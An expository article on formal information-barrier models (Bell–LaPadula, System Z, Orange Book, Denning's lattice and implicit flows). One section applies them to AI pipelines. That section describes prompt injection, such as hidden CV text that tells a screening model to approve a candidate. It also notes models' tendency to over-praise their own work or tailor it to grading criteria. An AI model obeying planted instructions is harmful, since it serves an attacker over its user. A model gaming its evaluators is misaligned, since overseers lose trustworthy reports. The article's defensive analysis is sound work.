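# Formal models of information barriers: Bell–LaPadula, Brewer–Nash and noninterference, and their use for AI pipelines

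## What an access-control model specifies

An access-control model is a set of mathematical rules that determine which people and programs in a computer system may read or write which information. The best-known early models date from the 1970s, when the United States military wanted to keep classified and ordinary data on the same machine. Later authors extended the approach to commercial secrets and to the trustworthiness of data. All these models describe information barriers, which are rules that keep information held by one person, group or program from reaching another.

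A firm that advises two competing oil companies may hold confidential plans from each that the other must not learn. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes the code of practice for an analyst in such a firm. An analyst with inside knowledge of Oil Company A may not advise Oil Company B, but may advise a bank, which competes with neither, and may use general market information. In the United Kingdom in the late 1980s, the Stock Exchange's requirements for Chinese Walls had the authority of law.

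The barrier here separates colleagues. With paper files, the firm could maintain it with locked cabinets and a memo. Once both clients' files are on one shared computer, someone has to define the barrier precisely enough for a machine to enforce it, which requires some terminology.

### Containers and their labels

A subject is an active party that reads and writes, usually a running program acting for someone. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, distinguishes subjects from users, who are human beings. One user can have many subjects at once, with different permissions. If John has a Top Secret clearance but logs in at the Secret level, the programs he runs get only Secret privileges.

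An object is a named container of information, such as a file, a message or a database record. Sandhu points out that the models don't formally define "object" and that "container" is only an informal description. The rules govern access to containers, so they protect information only while it stays in containers the rules cover.

A label is the mark on a subject or object that the access rules compare. The pattern comes from military paperwork, which *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) summarises. Each document has a sensitivity level (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret) and may also belong to one or more compartments, which are subject areas such as nuclear weapons. A reader needs both a high enough clearance and admission to every compartment marked on the document. In the advisory firm, each client's name would be a compartment.

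### Policy and mechanism

Labels restrict access only if some mechanism checks them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel working for the US Air Force, set out the requirements for such a mechanism. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share computers. Otherwise it had to buy separate machines or clear every user for the most sensitive data on the system. The panel thought that a proper solution might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent. The operating systems of the day could not provide one, and the panel knew of no team of testers that had tried to break into them and failed.

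The panel's proposal was the reference monitor, a trusted component that checks every access against the rules. One can picture the rules as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and in each cell the operations that the subject may perform on the object. Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism:

- nobody can tamper with it;
- it runs on every access, without exception;
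- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The report shows how an existing system on a Honeywell 635 computer fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and the hardware suspended its check during most of that work. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

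A policy states what must hold, such as which analyst may see which client's plans. A reference monitor is a mechanism that enforces the policy. A perfect mechanism will enforce a foolish policy just as reliably as a sensible one. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* mocks the corporate policy that data shall be available only to those with a "need-to-know". Such a policy doesn't specify who decides what anyone needs to know, or how.

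Formal models exist to close gaps of this kind. Landwehr argues that a secure system has to be demonstrably secure, and that nobody can demonstrate that a design satisfies a regulation written in loose English. With a formal model, designers can argue first that the model captures the regulation and then that the system obeys the model. They can prove the second claim, but the first remains a matter of judgement, and many of the later disputes over these models are about whether they capture the regulation.

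### The program that leaks

Most everyday computers use discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who can access it. Its weakness is that it does not restrict copying, which Sandhu illustrates with three users. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick can copy the contents into a new file and, as the owner of the copy, let Harry read it.

Suppose instead that Dick is loyal and edits his files with a text editor that Harry wrote. The editor works well, but whenever Dick opens Tom's file, it also copies the file without Dick noticing and gives Harry permission to read the copy. A program that does a useful job while secretly misusing the permissions of whoever runs it is called a Trojan horse. Landwehr credits the term to Dan Edwards, a member of the 1972 Air Force panel.

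Trojan horses had no equivalent in paper systems. As Landwehr observes, pens and safes are passive and cannot easily leak a document unless the person using them cooperates. A shared computer, however, runs programs written by people the user has never met. Sandhu considers it hardly practical to require that every program be free of Trojan horses, especially with a high degree of assurance.

The alternative is mandatory access control, in which the access rules apply to the whole system and individual users cannot waive them. These rules have to cover writing as well as reading. A rule about reading alone would stop Harry from opening Tom's file, but it would not stop the editor, which legitimately reads the file on Dick's behalf and then leaks the contents by writing them elsewhere. So the system must also prevent a program that can read secret files from writing to places where uncleared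 people can read. Bell and LaPadula gave the classic formulation of these two restrictions in 1973.

Write rules of this kind apply to programs, not people. An officer with a Secret clearance may write an unclassified letter because the system's owners trust the officer to leave the secrets out. They don't trust the officer's word processor to do the same. Sandhu states that, without knowing what a program does, one must assume that information flows from everything it reads to everything it writes. This pessimistic assumption blocks plenty of harmless activity, but it means that nobody has to understand the program.

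### Ordering the labels

To apply such rules, a machine must be able to compare any two labels. Label X dominates label Y if a holder of X may read what is marked Y. The four military levels alone are easy to compare because they are ranked in a single order. Compartments, which the mathematical literature usually calls categories, complicate the comparison.

Consider two levels, Secret above Unclassified, and two categories, A and B, which might stand for the two oil companies. A label consists of one level and a set of categories. There are four possible sets (neither category, A alone, B alone, or both), so there are 2 × 4 = 8 labels. The comparison rule is:

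The pair (level 1, set 1) dominates (level 2, set 2) exactly when level 1 is at least as high as level 2 and set 1 contains everything in set 2.

By this rule, (Secret, {A}) dominates (Unclassified, {A}). It does not dominate (Unclassified, {B}), because its set lacks B, and raising its level would not change that. (Unclassified, {B}) does not dominate (Secret, {A}) either. The two labels are therefore incomparable, and someone who holds one may not read material labelled with the other, as in the analyst's barrier.

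An ordering that permits incomparable pairs is a partial order. Formally, three things must hold:

- every label dominates itself;
- if X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z;
- two different labels never dominate each other.

The eight labels also form a lattice, which is a partial order in which any two labels have a least label above both, called their join, and a greatest label below both. The join is what a system needs when somebody combines information, since it is the lowest label that the mixture can safely bear. One computes it by taking the higher of the two levels and merging the two sets:

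join of (Secret, {A}) and (Unclassified, {B}) = (Secret, {A, B}).

A memorandum that drew on both sources would get this label, and no analyst in the advisory firm should be able to read it. Using the least upper bound prevents needless secrecy. Both (Unclassified, {A, B}) and (Secret, {A, B}) are upper bounds of (Unclassified, {A}) and (Unclassified, {B}), but only the first is their join.

The number of possible labels doubles with each new category, but people use few of them. Sandhu reports a lattice based on common military practice, with four levels and eight categories, in which 21 of the 1,024 possible labels were in use.

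However the labels are chosen, the join can't account for what pieces of information reveal in combination. Landwehr imagines a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and, separately, the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". Each might be unclassified, and the join of two unclassified labels is unclassified, yet the captioned photograph could be top secret. The lattice tracks only where information came from, so someone still has to notice what the combination means.

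### Roles in an AI pipeline

These old rules may have a new use with language models. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and on its context, which is the text it receives during one run. Developers increasingly divide a large job among several roles. Each role is a language model with its own context and perhaps its own tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a web browser. Typically a planner decides what to do, an executor does it and an evaluator judges the result.

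In 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a pipeline of this kind for building software. The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The executor, which the engineer calls the generator, wrote the application. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would, and sent the work back with criticisms if it fell below a set standard. The roles communicated by writing files for one another. In the first version they all ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so they had different contexts and tools but the same weights.

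The engineer separated the executor from the evaluator because models tend to praise their own work, even when a human observer can see that it is mediocre. Separating the roles means deciding what each may read. In an earlier experiment on web design, the engineer showed the grading criteria to both the executor and the evaluator. A developer who feared that the executor would tailor its work to the criteria might prefer to hide them from it, which would require an information barrier much like the one in the advisory firm. The older vocabulary of access control seems to carry over easily. An active role is a subject, the files are objects, and the ordinary software that decides which files go into which context is the natural place for a reference monitor.

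Prompt injection is a counterpart to the Trojan horse. An attacker plants instructions in material that a language model is supposed to treat as data, such as a line of hidden text in a job applicant's CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate. The attack works because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data within a prompt, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025.

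Nobody has fixed prompt injection since. In June 2026, a researcher from OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In November, Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that training on more such attacks had left AI agents easier to hijack.

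Much like Dick's editor, a hijacked model uses one person's permissions to serve another. It is arguably harder to guard against, since the developer need not have hidden anything in it and the attacker only has to supply some text. Mandatory rules look attractive here because they do not rely on the program behaving well. David C likewise advises developers to focus on conventional safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

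It is less clear that the containers carry over to AI pipelines. A file has clear boundaries and can be labelled, but a model's context may mix a user's request, a stranger's web page and another role's notes in one stretch of text, and its weights hold traces of a vast body of unlabelled training text. This leaves open whether rules on labelled containers can specify what each role in a pipeline may read, and whether a trained model satisfies the assumptions behind those rules.

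## Bell–LaPadula and its critics, 1972–1987

*B2 Security Evaluation*, Van Vleck's history of the Multics operating system, reports that in the early 1970s the US Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted a single time-sharing computer for people with different clearances. The center eventually bought Multics. Time-sharing lets many users work on one machine at once from separate terminals, so the computer's memory would hold both secret and unclassified files. The Air Force gave the problem to Major Roger Schell, who convened the 1972 panel that proposed the reference monitor.

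Schell had little faith in testing. Attackers broke into systems even after their owners had spent millions of dollars on patches, and a system that withstood attack might only have been tested by an unimaginative team. He argued that with a mathematical model, an evaluator could verify that the software implemented the model instead of having to think of every possible attack. Between 1972 and 1976, his division paid two research groups to work on such models (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research company, developed the version that became standard.

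### What a state contains

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, treated a computer as a machine that moves from state to state as subjects make requests. A state is a triple (b, M, f):

- b is the set of current accesses. In later versions of the model each member is itself a triple (s, o, x), which means that subject s now has access to object o in mode x.
- M is the access matrix, a table of the modes in which each subject may have access to each object.
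- f is a group of functions that assign labels to subjects and objects.

M records which files a user has permission to open, and b records which are open now. An analyst may have permission for a hundred files and have two open.

There are four modes, which differ in whether the subject can observe the contents of the object and whether it can alter them.

| Mode | Observe | Alter |
|---|---|---|
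| read | yes | no |
| append | no | yes |
| write | yes | yes |
| execute | no | no |

"Write" here includes reading, as when someone edits a document on screen. Append lets the subject add material without seeing what is already there. Bell and LaPadula conceded in a footnote that running a program normally reveals something of its contents, so their abstract execute mode is not what real hardware provides.

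The functions in f give each object one label, its classification, and each subject two, its clearance and its current level. The clearance is the highest label at which the subject may work. The current level is the label at which it is working now, and the clearance must dominate it.

### What makes a state secure

A state is secure if every current access (s, o, x) meets three conditions. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) uses ≥ to mean "dominates".

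- Simple security property: if x is read or write, then clearance(s) ≥ classification(o).
- *-property (pronounced "star property"): if x is read, then current-level(s) ≥ classification(o); if x is append, then classification(o) ≥ current-level(s); if x is write, the two labels are equal.
- Discretionary security property: x appears in M, in the cell for s and o.

The first two rules of the Bell–LaPadula model, the simple security property and the star property, are usually summarized as "no read up, no write down". The third, the discretionary security property, also requires the owner's permission, so a clearance alone is not enough to open a file.

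The *-property applies only to untrusted subjects. A trusted subject is exempt because the system's designers rely on it not to leak information. For untrusted subjects, the simple security property is redundant, because the *-property lets a subject read only objects at or below its current level, and its clearance always dominates that level.

Bell and LaPadula's first report, of March 1973, defined security by a read rule alone. Near its end, they noted that a subject with append access to a low file might add material that deserves a higher classification, and somebody with a low clearance could then read it. They wrote that a system must prevent this, but the report had no rule that did.

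The second volume, dated the end of May, supplied the *-property. In its original form, the rule compared objects in pairs, and the label of anything a subject could alter had to dominate the label of anything it could observe at the same time. Whenever a subject asked for another object, the system had to check every object the subject already had open. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, the third volume of the series, introduced the current level to avoid this search. If everything a subject observes is labelled at or below its current level, and everything it alters is labelled at or above that level, then every pair satisfies the rule and each request needs only one comparison.

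The *-property exists to stop Trojan horses from leaking secrets. In a passage from their 1976 report that Rushby reproduces, Bell and LaPadula explain that they expect the model to provide "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself". Without the *-property, a malicious program could therefore pass a secret along by putting it into a container with too low a label.

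Because the model protects containers, its states consist of permissions and labels and do not represent what a file contains. Suppose an officer logs in at Unclassified and types a secret from memory into an unclassified file. Every condition still holds, because the program had the right to alter that file and the model has no place to record that the sentence was secret. The conditions also hold if somebody labelled a file wrongly at the start. Rushby noticed a second, unstated assumption, that the machine confines each program to the accesses listed in b. If a program can reach a file that b does not list, the conditions on b give little protection.

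### Three programs and four files

At the advisory firm with two competing oil companies as clients, for example, Ann advises Company A, Ben advises Company B, and Cath sends out the firm's public newsletter. Each runs one program, whose current level equals its clearance. The matrix M permits every access, so only the labels matter. The table lists the accesses that both the simple security property and the *-property allow. It omits execute, which neither property restricts.

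| | Plan of A (Secret, {A}) | Plan of B (Secret, {B}) | Joint memo (Secret, {A, B}) | Newsletter (Unclassified, no category) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's program (Secret, {A}) | read, append, write | none | append | read |
| Ben's program (Secret, {B}) | none | read, append, write | append | read |
| Cath's program (Unclassified, no category) | append | append | append | read, append, write |

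Ann and Ben cannot read or write each other's files, because neither label dominates the other. Both can add to the joint memo but cannot read it.

Cath's row shows that her program may add text to every secret file in the firm, even though she has no clearance. This doesn't threaten secrecy, because information only flows upwards. But the added text could ruin the files, so Kenneth Biba soon proposed separate rules for trustworthiness.

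Now drop the *-property and keep the read rule. Ann opens the plan of A with an editor that contains a Trojan horse.

1. The editor reads the plan. Ann's clearance dominates its label, so the read rule is satisfied.
2. The editor appends a copy to the newsletter. The read rule sets no condition on append.
3. Ben's program reads the newsletter, as anyone may.

Ben now has the plan of his client's rival, yet no access broke the read rule. The *-property would block the second step, because the newsletter's label does not dominate (Secret, {A}).

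Ann gets the same refusal when she only wants to correct a misprint in the newsletter. To do that, she has to start a session at Unclassified. Her clearance doesn't change, but the program she runs in that session can write to the newsletter and cannot open the plan.

### The Basic Security Theorem

The three conditions apply to one state, and a running computer passes through millions. Bell and LaPadula wanted to know what a designer must check to be sure that all of them are secure. Their answer was the Basic Security Theorem. In the form it had reached by 1976, a system is secure if and only if its initial state is secure and every transition satisfies two requirements:

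1. Any access that the transition adds meets the three conditions under the new labels and the new matrix.
2. Any existing access that would fail the conditions under the new labels and the new matrix is gone after the transition.

The proof is by induction on the number of transitions. The initial state is secure by assumption. Suppose the state after n − 1 transitions is secure, and take any access in the state after the nth transition. If that transition added the access, the first requirement guarantees that the access meets the conditions. If the transition kept the access from the previous state, the second requirement guarantees the same, since the transition would otherwise have removed it. The new state is therefore secure, and by induction so is every state the system reaches. Conversely, a transition that broke either requirement would leave a forbidden access in place, and the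 system would have reached an insecure state.

The first version, from 1973, was simpler still because it required labels to stay the same across a transition (f = f*). An old access could therefore never become improper, and only new ones needed checking. The same report contains a revised theorem for systems in which labels do change. It allows clearances to rise and classifications to fall "without security compromise", on the ground that a clearance that dominates a file's label will still dominate it after the label drops. This is correct for the read rule, but it also means that a system could declare every file unclassified and still count as "secure" under the theorem.

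Bell and LaPadula applied the model by writing eleven rules patterned on the functions of Multics. For example, when a subject asks to read an object, the first rule, get-read, compares the object's classification with the subject's clearance and, if the subject is untrusted, with the subject's current level. If both comparisons succeed, the rule adds the access to b. Otherwise, it leaves the state unchanged. A designer can prove the whole system secure by showing that each rule turns secure states into secure states.

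Bell and LaPadula valued the theorem because it made security an inductive property, which can be checked one step at a time. By contrast, they thought deadlock, in which programs wait for one another indefinitely, was harder to rule out. Others expected more of the theorem. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that in 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that theorems of this kind had shown the kernel, the small core of software that enforces the rules, to be "penetration-proof" in its design. By 1983 people were citing the theorem as a reason to prefer the Bell–LaPadula model to its rivals.

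### A proof that works for a leaking system

In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory argued that this reasoning was worthless. He replaced the *-property with roughly its opposite, the †-property, which lets a subject write to an object only if the subject's current level dominates the object's classification. A subject with a high current level may therefore write to an unclassified file, for which McLean's example was the *Washington Post*. Under this rule, Ann's editor may copy the plan of A straight into the newsletter.

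McLean then defined a "secure" state as one that satisfies the simple security property, the discretionary property and the †-property, and proved the Basic Security Theorem for it. The proof is the same induction, in which the first requirement ensures that new accesses meet the conditions and the second ensures that old ones still do. It does not depend on what the conditions are, so the theorem would hold even if people could read only files above their clearance. Marv Schaefer, one of the architects of the government's security criteria, had suggested this reversed rule and challenged McLean to prove the theorem for it.

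McLean concluded that the theorem holds because states come in a numbered sequence, not because of anything particular to security. It amounts to the claim that a system that starts out secure and never does anything insecure will stay secure. He granted that Bell and LaPadula had claimed little more for it. He objected that the field had come to expect such a theorem from every new model, though this made it no easier to answer the two hard questions of whether a definition of security is a good one and whether a real system meets it.

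This is enough to reject the theorem as evidence, but one can still think that Bell and LaPadula defined security correctly, because the *-property blocks the leak through the newsletter and the †-property does not. To attack the definition, McLean needed a system that met their actual conditions and still leaked.

### System Z

McLean circulated a system he called System Z in an electronic forum in June 1986 and published it the following year in *Reasoning About Security Models*. It has a secure initial state and only one kind of action. When any subject requests any access to any object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest label, enters the permission in the matrix and grants the access.

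Suppose the firm's computer runs System Z, and Cath's program, at Unclassified, asks to read A's plan, which is at (Secret, {A}). System Z lowers everything in the firm to Unclassified, adds the permission to the matrix and lets Cath read the plan. The new state is secure by all three conditions. The simple security property holds because Cath's clearance now equals the plan's label, the *-property holds because her current level equals it too, and the matrix contains the permission.

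The definition fails because it checks each state separately, while the harm occurs in the transition between states. McLean concluded that no definition based only on secure states can be adequate, and that it must also restrict transitions. He defined a secure action, roughly, as one that adds an access only while all labels stay fixed, or changes a label only while the accesses stay fixed and are still allowed under the new label. System Z violates this definition because it changes labels and grants access in a single transition.

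McLean acknowledged that his own version was still too lax. It lets the system lower a file's label whenever nobody has the file open. System Z could therefore comply in two steps, by relabelling the closed file and then opening it.

Rushby found much the same weakness by another route, in a draft dated two days before System Z appeared in the forum. The last of Bell and LaPadula's eleven rules lets a subject change an object's classification, and one of its checks forbids untrusted subjects to lower it. Rushby observed that the rule would satisfy the formal definition of security without that check, although any real security depends on it. So Bell and LaPadula had known that free downgrading was dangerous and had written a sensible rule against it, but had not put the prohibition into the definition.

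### Bell's reply and tranquillity

Some readers of the forum answered System Z with "Who cares?". Others argued that the model had always included a tranquillity principle, which prohibits changing an object's label, at least while somebody is using the object. McLean replied that the 1976 report never mentions this principle and that the eleventh rule breaks it. A third group held that the eleven rules were themselves part of the definition, but McLean pointed out that the report presents them as one solution among others, tailored to Multics.

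On tranquillity, the documents partly support both sides. The condition f = f* in the first theorem of 1973 is tranquillity in its strictest form. But it was a premise of that theorem, not part of the definition of a secure system, and the revised theorem in the same report dropped it. By 1976 Bell and LaPadula had written rules that change labels.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, accepted that System Z meets the definition but denied that this was a fault. He described a model as a deliberate simplification for studying a problem, and compared his own to Newton's account of the solar system, which nobody faults for leaving out the weak nuclear force. He and LaPadula had defined three aspects of security exactly and said in print that there were others. If System Z conflicts with a designer's intuition, the designer can add a condition that excludes it. Bell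 argued that McLean had shown that two definitions differ, but was treating his own intuition as a standard when he concluded that one of them was inadequate.

Bell also described a machine on which regrading everything would be right. Forward observers, soldiers who work near enemy lines, carry it on their backs. If capture is imminent, the machine overwrites every file and then marks them all unclassified. In Bell's story, a modeller finds this rule in the design, thinks it odd, and asks the designer whether she meant it. She is horrified and removes it in one version of the story, and explains why the soldiers need it in the other.

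The story is a good defence of the model as a design aid, because the model got the two people talking, but not as a test of security. The regrading is harmless only because the machine has wiped the files first, and Bell himself notes that the model does not show the overwriting. The emergency procedure and the catastrophe therefore look the same in the model, and somebody has to ask the designer which one it is.

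To repair the model, Bell distinguished two kinds of tranquillity. Under strong tranquillity, object labels never change after the initial state. Under weak tranquillity, they change only when a subject with the authority to change them explicitly requests it. Strong tranquillity, if it also covers subjects, rules out System Z, because that system's only action is to change labels. Banning label changes only for files in use would not be enough, because the system could relabel A's plan while the file was closed.

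Subjects need a version of the rule too. Sandhu's lecture slides, *System Z*, compare several variants of the model. A subject's level can safely rise during its work, provided the subject loses the right to write to anything now below it. Letting the level fall is unsafe even if the subject gives up its high files, because memory or the processor's registers may still hold what the program read. All the variants, including System Z, satisfy the Basic Security Theorem.

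McLean thought strict tranquillity too restrictive for practical use, and he seems right, since governments declassify documents and clients publish their plans. Weak tranquillity permits such changes, but it then requires rules about who may lower a label and on what grounds, which the three conditions do not provide.

McLean and Bell agreed on nearly all the facts, including that System Z satisfies the 1976 definition and that a restriction on changing labels excludes it. Whether this made the model inadequate depends largely on what it was meant to do. It is still a sound description of three things a secure system ought to do. But it can't serve as the certificate of security that the US government wanted, because a system can satisfy it and still give every secret to anyone who asks.

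### The Orange Book and Multics

In August 1983 the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, published its criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Its seven classes, from lowest to highest, are D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Class B2 requires mandatory access control over all subjects and objects, a formally documented security policy and strict control over changes to the software. A1 adds formal methods of design and verification. McLean cites the Orange Book's claim that the *-property is sufficient to prevent Trojan horses from compromising information. System Z is a counterexample to this claim, which holds only if relabelling is also limited.

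Multics was the natural candidate for B2. It began at MIT as a general time-sharing system. Its manufacturer, Honeywell, later added labels on all objects and users for the Air Force, with checks for the simple security property and the *-property. The Data Services Center installed six machines, two of which held information at several levels, and required every user of its classified systems to have some clearance. Honeywell shipped the same software to all its other customers with every file and user at the lowest label. The mandatory rules were present on those machines but blocked nothing, and System Z leaves a computer in the same condition.

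The evaluation, which began in December 1982, was not fully independent. Schaefer recalled in Van Vleck's history that the Orange Book was written with the Air Force's Multics in mind as its example of B2. Bell, who was then at the National Security Agency, looked at the paperwork and found nothing that connected the design documents to the model they cited. He volunteered to write a list matching each function to a rule of the model, or to several rules in succession. The Multics designers replied that some functions on his list were not visible to users and that others were missing. After a few rounds of corrections, both sides were satisfied. The work was sensible, but it came about a decade after the system went into service, and it depended on informed people agreeing on an interpretation.

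From February to July 1984 the evaluators tried to break in. They listed 106 possible flaws, investigated 84 of them and confirmed 70. Three-quarters of the flaws were not exploitable, but five gave an attacker control of the whole system. Olin Sibert, a consultant on the team, had expected to find nothing serious. On the evening after the first day's discussion, he wrote an attack that hid a forged directory entry in the 168 characters available for a file path. It let him create an entry point into the most privileged part of the system.

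Most of the flaws were simple programming mistakes, which Honeywell corrected, and none was a design error. This reflects well on the architecture, but it also shows how much the model did not cover. The rules work only if the software implements them correctly, and even on this system, built by people who cared about security, an attacker could have bypassed them completely.

Multics received its B2 rating in September 1985. The final report appeared in June 1986, the same month the product was cancelled. Steve Lipner, who had managed Bell and LaPadula at MITRE, later judged that it was hard to call the Orange Book's result anything but failure if the goal was to create a rich supply of highly trustworthy systems with mandatory controls. He thought it had done better at persuading manufacturers to include some kind of security controls.

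### Why real systems needed trusted subjects

Even a flawless implementation of the *-property would have made a multilevel computer hard to use. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a print spooler, the program that collects documents and sends them to printers. To handle top-secret documents, the spooler must run at Top Secret. The *-property then forbids it to add anything to the queue of a printer with a lower label, even an unclassified document it has not altered. The designers can build a separate path to the printers for every label or exempt the spooler from the *-property.

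MITRE ran into such problems when it tried to build a kernel based on the model for a small computer, the PDP-11/45. Bell later wrote that the original *-property had been too simple and that this had led to trusted subjects. His 1974 report allowed the exemption only after someone had shown that the subject would not cause the kind of leak the *-property exists to prevent.

That demonstration takes a lot of work because it requires understanding what the program does. Mandatory rules were attractive because nobody had to understand the programs they confined. Each trusted subject reduces that advantage, and a working system needs many trusted subjects. Programs that make backups, restore files and connect to networks handle material at several levels. MITRE's demonstration kernel had about 1,000 instructions. Multics in 1974 had about 44,000 lines of code in its most privileged part and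 about 10,000 more in trusted processes. SCOMP, a smaller Honeywell system designed for high security from the start, used 23 processes to provide trusted functions.

A trusted subject with no malicious code can also leak information if labels change while it runs. Rushby describes a case, which he credits to T. Taylor, where a trusted program is copying one Secret file into another, a permitted operation. During the copy, a second subject with a high enough level raises the source file's label to Top Secret and writes top-secret material into it. The trusted program keeps copying, so the material ends up in a file marked Secret. Someone checking the program could easily overlook the possibility of a label changing during the copy, and so find nothing wrong. Rushby's remedy is to forbid changing a file's label while any subject has the file open.

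## Labels that follow data and labels for trustworthiness, 1969–1987

Bell and LaPadula's rules compare labels that somebody has already assigned. In an older design, the computer worked out a new file's label from the files that the user's programs had opened earlier.

### The high-water mark

Weissman's *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (1969) described software that the System Development Corporation had written for classified work on an IBM 360 computer. The system gave each terminal session, which Weissman called a job, its own clearance, consisting of the lower of the user's and the terminal's levels and only the categories that both held. For example, a user with a Top Secret clearance at a Secret terminal got a Secret job.

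The system also kept a running label for each job, starting at the lowest level with no categories. Whenever the job opened a file, the system replaced the running label with the join of that label and the file's. Weissman called the running label the high-water mark, after the ring that shows how full a bath has been. A new file received the current mark when the job created it and again when the job closed it, in case the mark had risen in between.

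Suppose Ann's job opens the firm's newsletter, then creates and closes a file of notes, which is labeled Unclassified. She then opens the plan of Company A, which raises the mark to (Secret, {A}), and types a lunch order into a second new file. That file is labeled Secret too. Weissman acknowledged that the scheme "tends to overclassify" files created late in a job, though he thought it rarely gave a file too low a label. Operations staff feared too many over-classified files, while security officers worried about under-classified ones. His compromise relied on people making most new files from existing ones.

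Existing files in ADEPT-50 kept their labels. A stricter scheme, also called high-water mark, relabels every file a job opens. The usual example is a shared dictionary. It becomes Confidential when someone writing a Confidential document looks up a word, then Secret when someone writing a Secret report checks a spelling. After someone uses it for a Top Secret briefing, hardly anyone in the building can open it, even though it has never contained any secrets. This is called label creep, the drift of labels towards the most restrictive one as information is combined.

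Fixed labels would have avoided the problem with ADEPT-50's dictionary, but they left a worse one. Denning noticed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that, as Weissman described the system, a Top Secret job could write to an existing file with a lower label. It could therefore copy a Top Secret file into an unclassified one, the leak that the *-property prevents.

### Denning's lattice

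Dorothy Denning, then at Purdue University, wanted rules for the flow of information as well as for access to the objects that hold it. In her model, information flows from object a to object b whenever a affects the value of b, and an object can be as small as a single program variable. She wrote A → B to mean that information labelled A may flow to an object labelled B, which is the same as "B dominates A". A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that this relation forbids.

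The military already used a lattice of labels. Denning argued that any sensible flow policy would have one, given four assumptions:

- there are finitely many labels;
- the relation → is a partial order;
- there is a lowest label, from which information may flow anywhere;
- any two labels have a join, which is their least upper bound, and anything computed from both kinds of information receives it.

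She defended the second and fourth mainly by showing what goes wrong without them. If the rules let a program copy a to b and b to c but not a to c, the prohibition is useless, because the program can copy a to c through b. The relation therefore has to be transitive, and once it is, a system that checks each operation separately has also checked every sequence of them. Similarly, permitting c := a + b while forbidding c := a is pointless, since a program can set b to zero and do the addition.

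These arguments are persuasive for most policies but not all. Sandhu gives the example of an organisation that wants secret material to reach the public only through a sanitising program. Such a policy allows information to flow from secret to sanitiser and from sanitiser to public, but not directly from secret to public. Designers usually handle this as an exception outside the lattice.

Denning suggested using the model for a database of names and salaries, with separate control over the names, the salaries and the pairs. With a lattice, one clerk can see the names and another the salaries, but a third can't see both lists without being allowed to see who earns what, because a clearance that dominates both labels also dominates their join. Landwehr's captioned photograph of the Statue of Liberty raises the same difficulty.

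### Fixed and updated labels

Denning distinguished two ways of binding a label to an object. Under static binding, the label is fixed, so the system must refuse any operation that would write information that the object's label does not permit. Under dynamic binding, the system performs the operation and changes the label to fit the new contents.

She thought a purely dynamic system was impractical because an unclassified user could raise his own clearance just by reading top-secret data. Changing an object's label can also send a message. If a program raises the label of a file that an uncleared colleague could open, the colleague sees the file vanish, and the two may have agreed beforehand that this means "0".

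Under either kind of binding, the system has to detect a flow before it can act on it. For example, a program might have a variable called secret, which holds a single bit and is labeled Secret, and a variable called public, which is labeled Unclassified.

```
public := 0
if secret = 1 then public := 1
```

The second line sets public to 1 if the secret bit is 1 and otherwise does nothing, leaving public at 0. Either way public ends up equal to secret, so anyone who can read public learns the bit. The program leaks the bit without copying it, because it stores only the constants 0 and 1, which aren't secret.

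Denning called this an implicit flow. It runs from the variable the program tests to the variable it might assign, even if the assignment doesn't take place. An explicit flow is a direct transfer, such as public := secret.

Bell–LaPadula's *-property blocks both explicit and implicit flows, along with many harmless writes. Tracking labels for each variable would permit more of those writes, but it requires a way to detect implicit flows.

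J. S. Fenton had designed an abstract computer for this purpose, the Data Mark Machine. It puts a label on the program counter, which tracks its place in the program. When the program enters a branch that depends on a secret, the machine joins the secret's label to the counter's label, then restores the old label when the program leaves the branch. Any assignment inside the branch must be permissible for the counter's label as well as for the data's. With static binding, the machine blocks public := 1 in the program above, so public is 0 in both cases. Fenton proved that this is enough to secure implicit flows when labels are fixed. Denning cautioned that a program could still signal a secret number by triggering that many blocked assignments, if the program's owner can read the record of them.

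The machine leaks information under dynamic binding. Fenton's own counterexample needs a third variable. At the start, a is Secret, and b and c are Unclassified.

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

| | If a is true | If a is false |
|---|---|---|
| After the second line | c is false, Unclassified | c is true, Secret |
| After the third line | b is true, Unclassified | b is false, Unclassified |

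In both columns, b ends up equal to a and is still labeled Unclassified. The machine changes a label only when it performs an assignment. When a is true, it skips the assignment to c, so c's unchanged value reveals something about a while its label stays the same. Denning showed that splitting the program between two processes produces the same leak, even if each process's label can only rise, because the second process starts afresh.

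Fenton and others proposed that when a program leaves a branch, the machine should restore the old value and label of any variable whose label rose inside the branch. Denning preferred to have the compiler work out beforehand which variables a branch might assign and insert an instruction to raise their labels whether or not the branch runs. This closes the leak but adds to label creep, since a variable can become Secret because of an assignment that never took place.

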